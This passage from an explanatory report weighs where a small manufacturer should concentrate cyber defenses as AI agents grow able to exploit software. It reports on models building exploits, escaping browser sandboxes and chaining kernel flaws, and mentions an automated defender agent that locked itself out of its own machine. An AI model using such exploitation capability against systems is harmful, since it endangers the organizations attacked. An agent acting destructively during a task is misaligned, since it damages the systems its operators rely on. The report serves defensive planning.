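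In mid-2026, AISI put that delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but on cyber ranges it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. Skill at separate steps may therefore spread sooner than the ability to carry out a whole attack, although AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than tasks.

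If the same delay applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. For Claude Mythos Preview, that delay would have meant an open-weight equivalent between August and November 2026. But AISI had cautioned against predictions like the one for Mythos Preview, and in Kang and colleagues' tests, the open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro still fell well short of Mythos Preview at building exploits.

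Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI's price per run was $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but these prices don't account for success rates. It is more useful to compare costs on tasks that both models always solved, where Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less.

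These savings matter most to gangs that attack thousands of weak targets, because a cheap model can do many of the easier steps. They help less with a long attack on one company, since DeepSeek V4-Pro did poorly on The Last Ones.

The prices also come from the developers' own services. An attacker who pays DeepSeek $1.19 for a run sends every request through DeepSeek's computers, where the company could in principle see it. Running the model privately avoids that, but the attacker must buy or rent suitable hardware and may pay more per run.

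## Where defenders should concentrate

Harrow Pumps can't improve every defense at once. It could strengthen its defenses at the steps where AI agents still often fail, such as staying undetected, or at the steps that have become cheap for attackers, such as exploiting a flaw the company hasn't patched. Most organizations should probably start with the cheap steps, but only with defenses that completely block a way in. Defenses that only lower an attacker's chances do more good at steps where one mistake can end the attack.

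### What each strategy can achieve

If the criminals had only one try at each step, it wouldn't matter which step Harrow made harder. Their chance of completing the attack would be the product of their chances at each step, so halving their chance at any step would halve their overall chance.

Retries change this. Suppose the criminals can attack their own copy of Harrow's remote-access server 50 times, with a 20% chance of success each time. They are almost certain to succeed at least once. If Harrow's supplier halves that chance to 10% by making the product harder to exploit, they still have a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once. At a step that attackers can rehearse, a defense helps little unless it brings their chance per attempt close to zero, for example by removing the flaw or taking the server off the internet.

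Partial improvements help more on the live network. The intruder in the earlier example, with a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of being caught on each attempt, eventually succeeded a third of the time. If better monitoring raised the chance of being caught to 45%, the intruder would succeed a tenth of the time.

Concentrating defenses on the steps where agents fail is risky if they fail because the model lacks the ability, since the next model may not have the same weakness, as happened on Zero Energy. It is safer when the obstacle is an outside constraint, such as a disconnected disk, which even a better model can't plug in.

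Repairing the cheap steps is hard for a different reason, because people keep finding new flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. But Harrow only has to deal with the flaws that an attacker can reach on its own systems, and it can reduce their number by exposing fewer systems.

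Recent attacks are another reason for defenders to start with the cheap steps. According to fromIT's *AI attack tools are finding forgotten systems in minutes*, the NCSC has seen more attacks run by AI tools since September, aimed at old websites, default passwords and open logins. fromIT sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. In early November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities. Both reports could be right if attackers are mostly using AI against old weaknesses.

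The two strategies also depend on each other. A commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as insider threats and operations against physical equipment. If so, a company that blocks the steps that are cheap for attackers should expect determined ones to try those areas next.

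### Tedious defenses and hard barriers

In their April 2026 post on Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues warned that defenses that only make an attack laborious may become considerably weaker, because models run at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. The warning was not about defenses that make an attack impossible unless the attacker has another flaw to exploit or a secret.

Suppose a protection adds 40 hours of dull work to an exploit. An expert who charges $100 an hour would want $4,000 for the extra work, and might prefer an easier target. If an agent can do the same work for $50, the protection hardly matters. An agent also doesn't get bored, and an attacker can run many copies at once.

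An attacker can't practically guess a good secret, even if guesses become a thousand times cheaper. Trying half the possible values of a 128-bit encryption key at a trillion guesses a second would take about five billion billion years.

Carlini and colleagues give two examples of hard barriers: loading the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory, and forbidding any area of memory from being both writable and executable. The first is weaker than "hard" suggests, because Mythos Preview got past it several times by using another flaw to learn the location. In one case the kernel exposed the location by design.

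In several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos Preview found many kernel flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but Linux's layered defenses stopped it from exploiting any of them remotely. When it started with an ordinary account on the machine, it took full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or sometimes four flaws. It did break into FreeBSD remotely, but there the usual protections happened not to cover the flawed code, and the kernel's location was predictable. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the protections made the difference. The Linux results are also from April, and later models are better at building exploits.

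A barrier that forces an attacker to find a second flaw may raise the cost of an attack less than expected. If an agent can find and confirm each flaw separately, the costs add instead of multiplying, so two flaws at $10,000 each cost $20,000. By contrast, doubling the length of a secret key squares the number of possible values.

Moving Harrow's sign-in page to an unusual address or blocking one common hacking tool makes an attack more tedious. Either step may create activity that the contractor notices, but Harrow shouldn't count on it to stop an agent.

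### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation. Attackers can study the fix during this time, and the tests of n-day exploits described earlier suggest that they can now turn it into an exploit in hours. The table compares those results with past attacks and with Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates companies' computers. All the figures come from Xiao and colleagues, who consider Autopatch one of the faster ways to patch. The model's times run from when it received the fix.

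| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview triggers its first Windows flaw | 31 minutes |
| It finishes its first Firefox exploit | Just under 1 hour |
| It has triggered 18 Windows flaws | Within 6 hours |
| It has finished eight Firefox exploits | About 12 hours |
| Autopatch has offered a patch to 90% of devices | 7 days |
| Autopatch forces a restart | Day 11 |
| A public exploit appears for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw | About 2 weeks |
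| The WannaCry attack of 2017 begins | 59 days |

A company on the Autopatch schedule would have finished patching about three days before the Citrix Bleed exploit appeared, and 48 days before WannaCry. That schedule used to be fast enough to patch before many attackers struck, but if an exploit takes one day to build, the same schedule leaves the company exposed for up to ten days.

Xiao and colleagues say that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any device had received the patch. This may be slightly too strong, since a service that reaches 90% of devices in a week presumably reaches some on the first day. The Windows times also leave out about two hours that the testers spent preparing files. Neither comes close to closing the ten-day gap.

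Harrow can close only part of the gap by installing updates faster. Firefox's fixes were public in its source code for a median of 19 days before users could install them, and Mythos Preview could have had its first exploit ready 18 days before the corrected version came out. Mozilla now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, but Harrow has to rely on its suppliers to do the same.

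Installing every update at once is also risky. Companies release updates in stages so that a faulty one breaks a few machines instead of all of them. Harrow could reasonably patch its remote-access server within hours and its office computers over several days, because a stranger can attack the server directly. The Windows exploits in the test worked only for someone who already had an account on the machine.

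Even immediate patching doesn't protect against zero-days. Lionel Litty, security chief at Menlo Security, argues in Computer Weekly that companies also need containment technology to limit what an intruder can do. His company sells such technology, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

Xiao and colleagues think reducing the supply of flaws would be more durable than patching them faster. They recommend moving critical components to memory-safe languages such as Rust, which normally prevent a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't. They also recommend protections that block a whole class of exploits, such as hardware that stops an attacker from redirecting a program to the wrong instructions. They expect these changes to greatly reduce what attackers can exploit, but give no figures for the effect or the cost.

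V8's sandbox, described earlier, provides some evidence about class-wide protections. It confined nearly all the public models tested in early 2026, but Mythos Preview often escaped it, and by September GPT-6 Astra could escape it on every flaw in the test. The sandbox seems to have delayed attackers by months, which is a useful but temporary benefit.

Software written in a memory-safe language can still have memory flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found one in virtual-machine software written in such a language. Programmers have to switch off some of the language's checks in code that communicates directly with hardware, and the flaw was in a section where they had done so.

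These languages also don't prevent logic flaws, which are mistakes in what a program is written to do. Mythos Preview found several that let a stranger become an administrator without signing in. Logic flaws are harder to confirm automatically than memory flaws, so removing memory flaws might still slow agents down.

Software makers would bear most of the cost, since they would have to rewrite and retest code that already works. They would spend less if they started with the components that read data from untrusted sources. Harrow can't rewrite its remote-access product, but it can ask about such rewrites when it next chooses a supplier.

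### Whether AI has weakened encryption

Encryption stops attackers only as long as nobody finds a flaw in the cipher or in the code that implements it. The weaknesses that Mythos Preview found in widely used cryptography libraries are programming mistakes in how the libraries implement standard methods such as TLS, which protects web traffic, and AES-GCM, which encrypts data. The ciphers themselves are unaffected. Some of the mistakes would let an attacker forge certificates or read encrypted messages, but an ordinary software update can fix them.

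The same post describes SHA-2, a standard method of producing a digital fingerprint of data, as still unbroken. Anthropic also published SHA-3 fingerprints of its secret vulnerability reports so that it could later prove it already had them, which would make little sense if it thought its model could break SHA-3.

This evidence is from April 2026 and doesn't rule out later mathematical results against a cipher. Such a result would be much harder to deal with, because every product that used the cipher would have to switch to another. Switching can take so long that the US standards agency NIST began work on quantum-resistant cryptography in 2016, when it expected capable quantum computers to be more than a decade away.

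### Which step each defense blocks

| Defense | Step it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Initial access and lateral movement with stolen passwords | Malicious files, software flaws, deceived help desks |
| Network separation | Lateral movement | Flaws in the separating equipment, permitted connections |
| Detection and response | Any step on the live network | Attacks that are quiet, or faster than the response |
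| Offline backups | Ransom for locked files | Threats to publish stolen data |

The main argument for passkeys and hardware keys is that their design leaves a deceived employee with no password to give away. They also protect against a method that agents have used against real organizations. But they work only if the sign-in software enforces them. Mythos Preview found flaws that let an attacker into an account with neither the password nor the second factor.

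The evidence for network separation is mixed. Defenders held one of Balassone and colleagues' two networks, perhaps because of stronger internal barriers, better passwords or both. Zero Energy's controls did not stop the two newest models. Separation by software settings is therefore best seen as a way to gain time. A machine with no connection is safer, since an agent needs a person or a device to carry something across.

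Newer models have improved less against detection than against any other defense, and average scores on Irregular's evasion tasks are still near 50%. Detection helps Harrow only if someone acts on the alert before the attack is over, so paying for night and weekend response would probably help more than buying another source of alerts.

An offline backup takes away the criminals' strongest threat, because they can't lock or delete a disk they can't reach. They can still threaten to publish Harrow's designs, but few victims now pay over stolen data alone. Harrow has to practice restoring its systems, and it should keep several older copies in case the intruders damaged the data before anyone noticed. The case for this defense again rests mostly on how it is designed, since the public tests of agents don't include restoring a company from backups.

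### What the NCSC advises

On December 1, 2026, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarizes its three priorities:

1. Reduce what is exposed to the internet. Organizations should disconnect anything that doesn't need to be online, patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor it continuously.
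2. Take legacy systems offline. If an internet-facing system is impossible to scan, patch or monitor, its owner should plan to remove or replace it, and until then assume that an intruder may already be inside.
3. Strengthen everything else, with passkeys where possible and multi-factor authentication elsewhere, tested backups, rehearsed responses to incidents, and no unsupported software.

The order mostly follows the second strategy, which starts with the cheap steps. The NCSC also suggests moving many internet-facing systems behind a corporate VPN, a service that staff sign in to before they can reach anything else. That would leave Harrow with fewer systems exposed to the internet, but the criminals got in through a VPN server. The advice works only if Harrow patches its VPN server much faster than before.

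The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards, though it said the test results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organization. It expected such attacks to be detectable and models with similar abilities to become openly available during 2027. It warned that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

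### Giving agents to the defenders

Defenders can run the same searches as attackers, and they can also fix what they find. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, describes a month-long trial in which teams from nine government organizations used AI to look for flaws in their public code. They spent £13,000 on tokens and recorded 407 findings, or about £32 per finding. Some were critical, including weaknesses that could have let outsiders bypass a login or run their own commands. The organizations fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

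The teams built their own tools. One team passed each project through six agents, each challenging the one before, and a person then checked the results. Another ran conventional scanners first, then had a model investigate how the separate findings might combine into an attack. In the trial, this kind of structure seemed to matter more than which leading model a team used. That fits the earlier evidence that newer models have improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

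The £32 cost per finding leaves out the time of the staff and the specialists from AISI and the NCSC who worked with them. The 407 findings include flaws that the organizations already knew about and had contained, and the case study doesn't give the number of critical findings. It shows that the method finds real problems at a low token cost, but not how much AI added, because it includes no comparison with an ordinary audit of the same code.

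Agents reported possible flaws much faster than people could check them, and every real one still had to go through the usual review and repair. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise defenders to use models for this work too, for example to remove duplicate reports and draft patches. They expect a difficult transition but think defenders will benefit more than attackers in the long run, as happened with earlier tools for finding flaws automatically.

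Agents could also respond to attacks. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three main uses of AI: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. An automated response is attractive to a company with a part-time contractor, but an automated defender can do damage. One in the Alias Robotics tests locked itself out of its own machine.

### Organizations that can't move this fast

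Many organizations can't patch within hours. A small company may have nobody responsible for patching. Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial controllers and medical devices often have fixed maintenance periods, software that only the vendor can change, or uptime guarantees. A water utility that buys from Harrow can't restart its pumps whenever a fix is released, and in some cases a hurried update could be more dangerous than the flaw.

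Not all of the most useful measures require speed. A company can disconnect a forgotten website once and never have to patch it again. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the NCSC also recommends automatic updates, including for devices with built-in software, and ranking fixes by risk where automatic updates aren't possible. Automatic updates are a good option for a small company. It will occasionally install a faulty update, but that is probably less dangerous than leaving a known flaw open for three weeks.

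The reply is weaker for industrial operators, whose equipment may have no update to install. The NCSC says they may have to replace such equipment, and The Record reports its warning that some legacy systems may no longer be viable if nobody can secure them. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames the exposure on years of buying "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment, but replacement is expensive and a small utility may not have the money.

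Until it does, the utility can disconnect its controllers from the internet, which is often much cheaper than replacing them. Some utilities rely on remote access for maintenance and would have to spend time and money sending an engineer to the site each time, but an attacker's agent would no longer have a way in from the internet. The utility can also keep its safety systems independent of the controllers, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.
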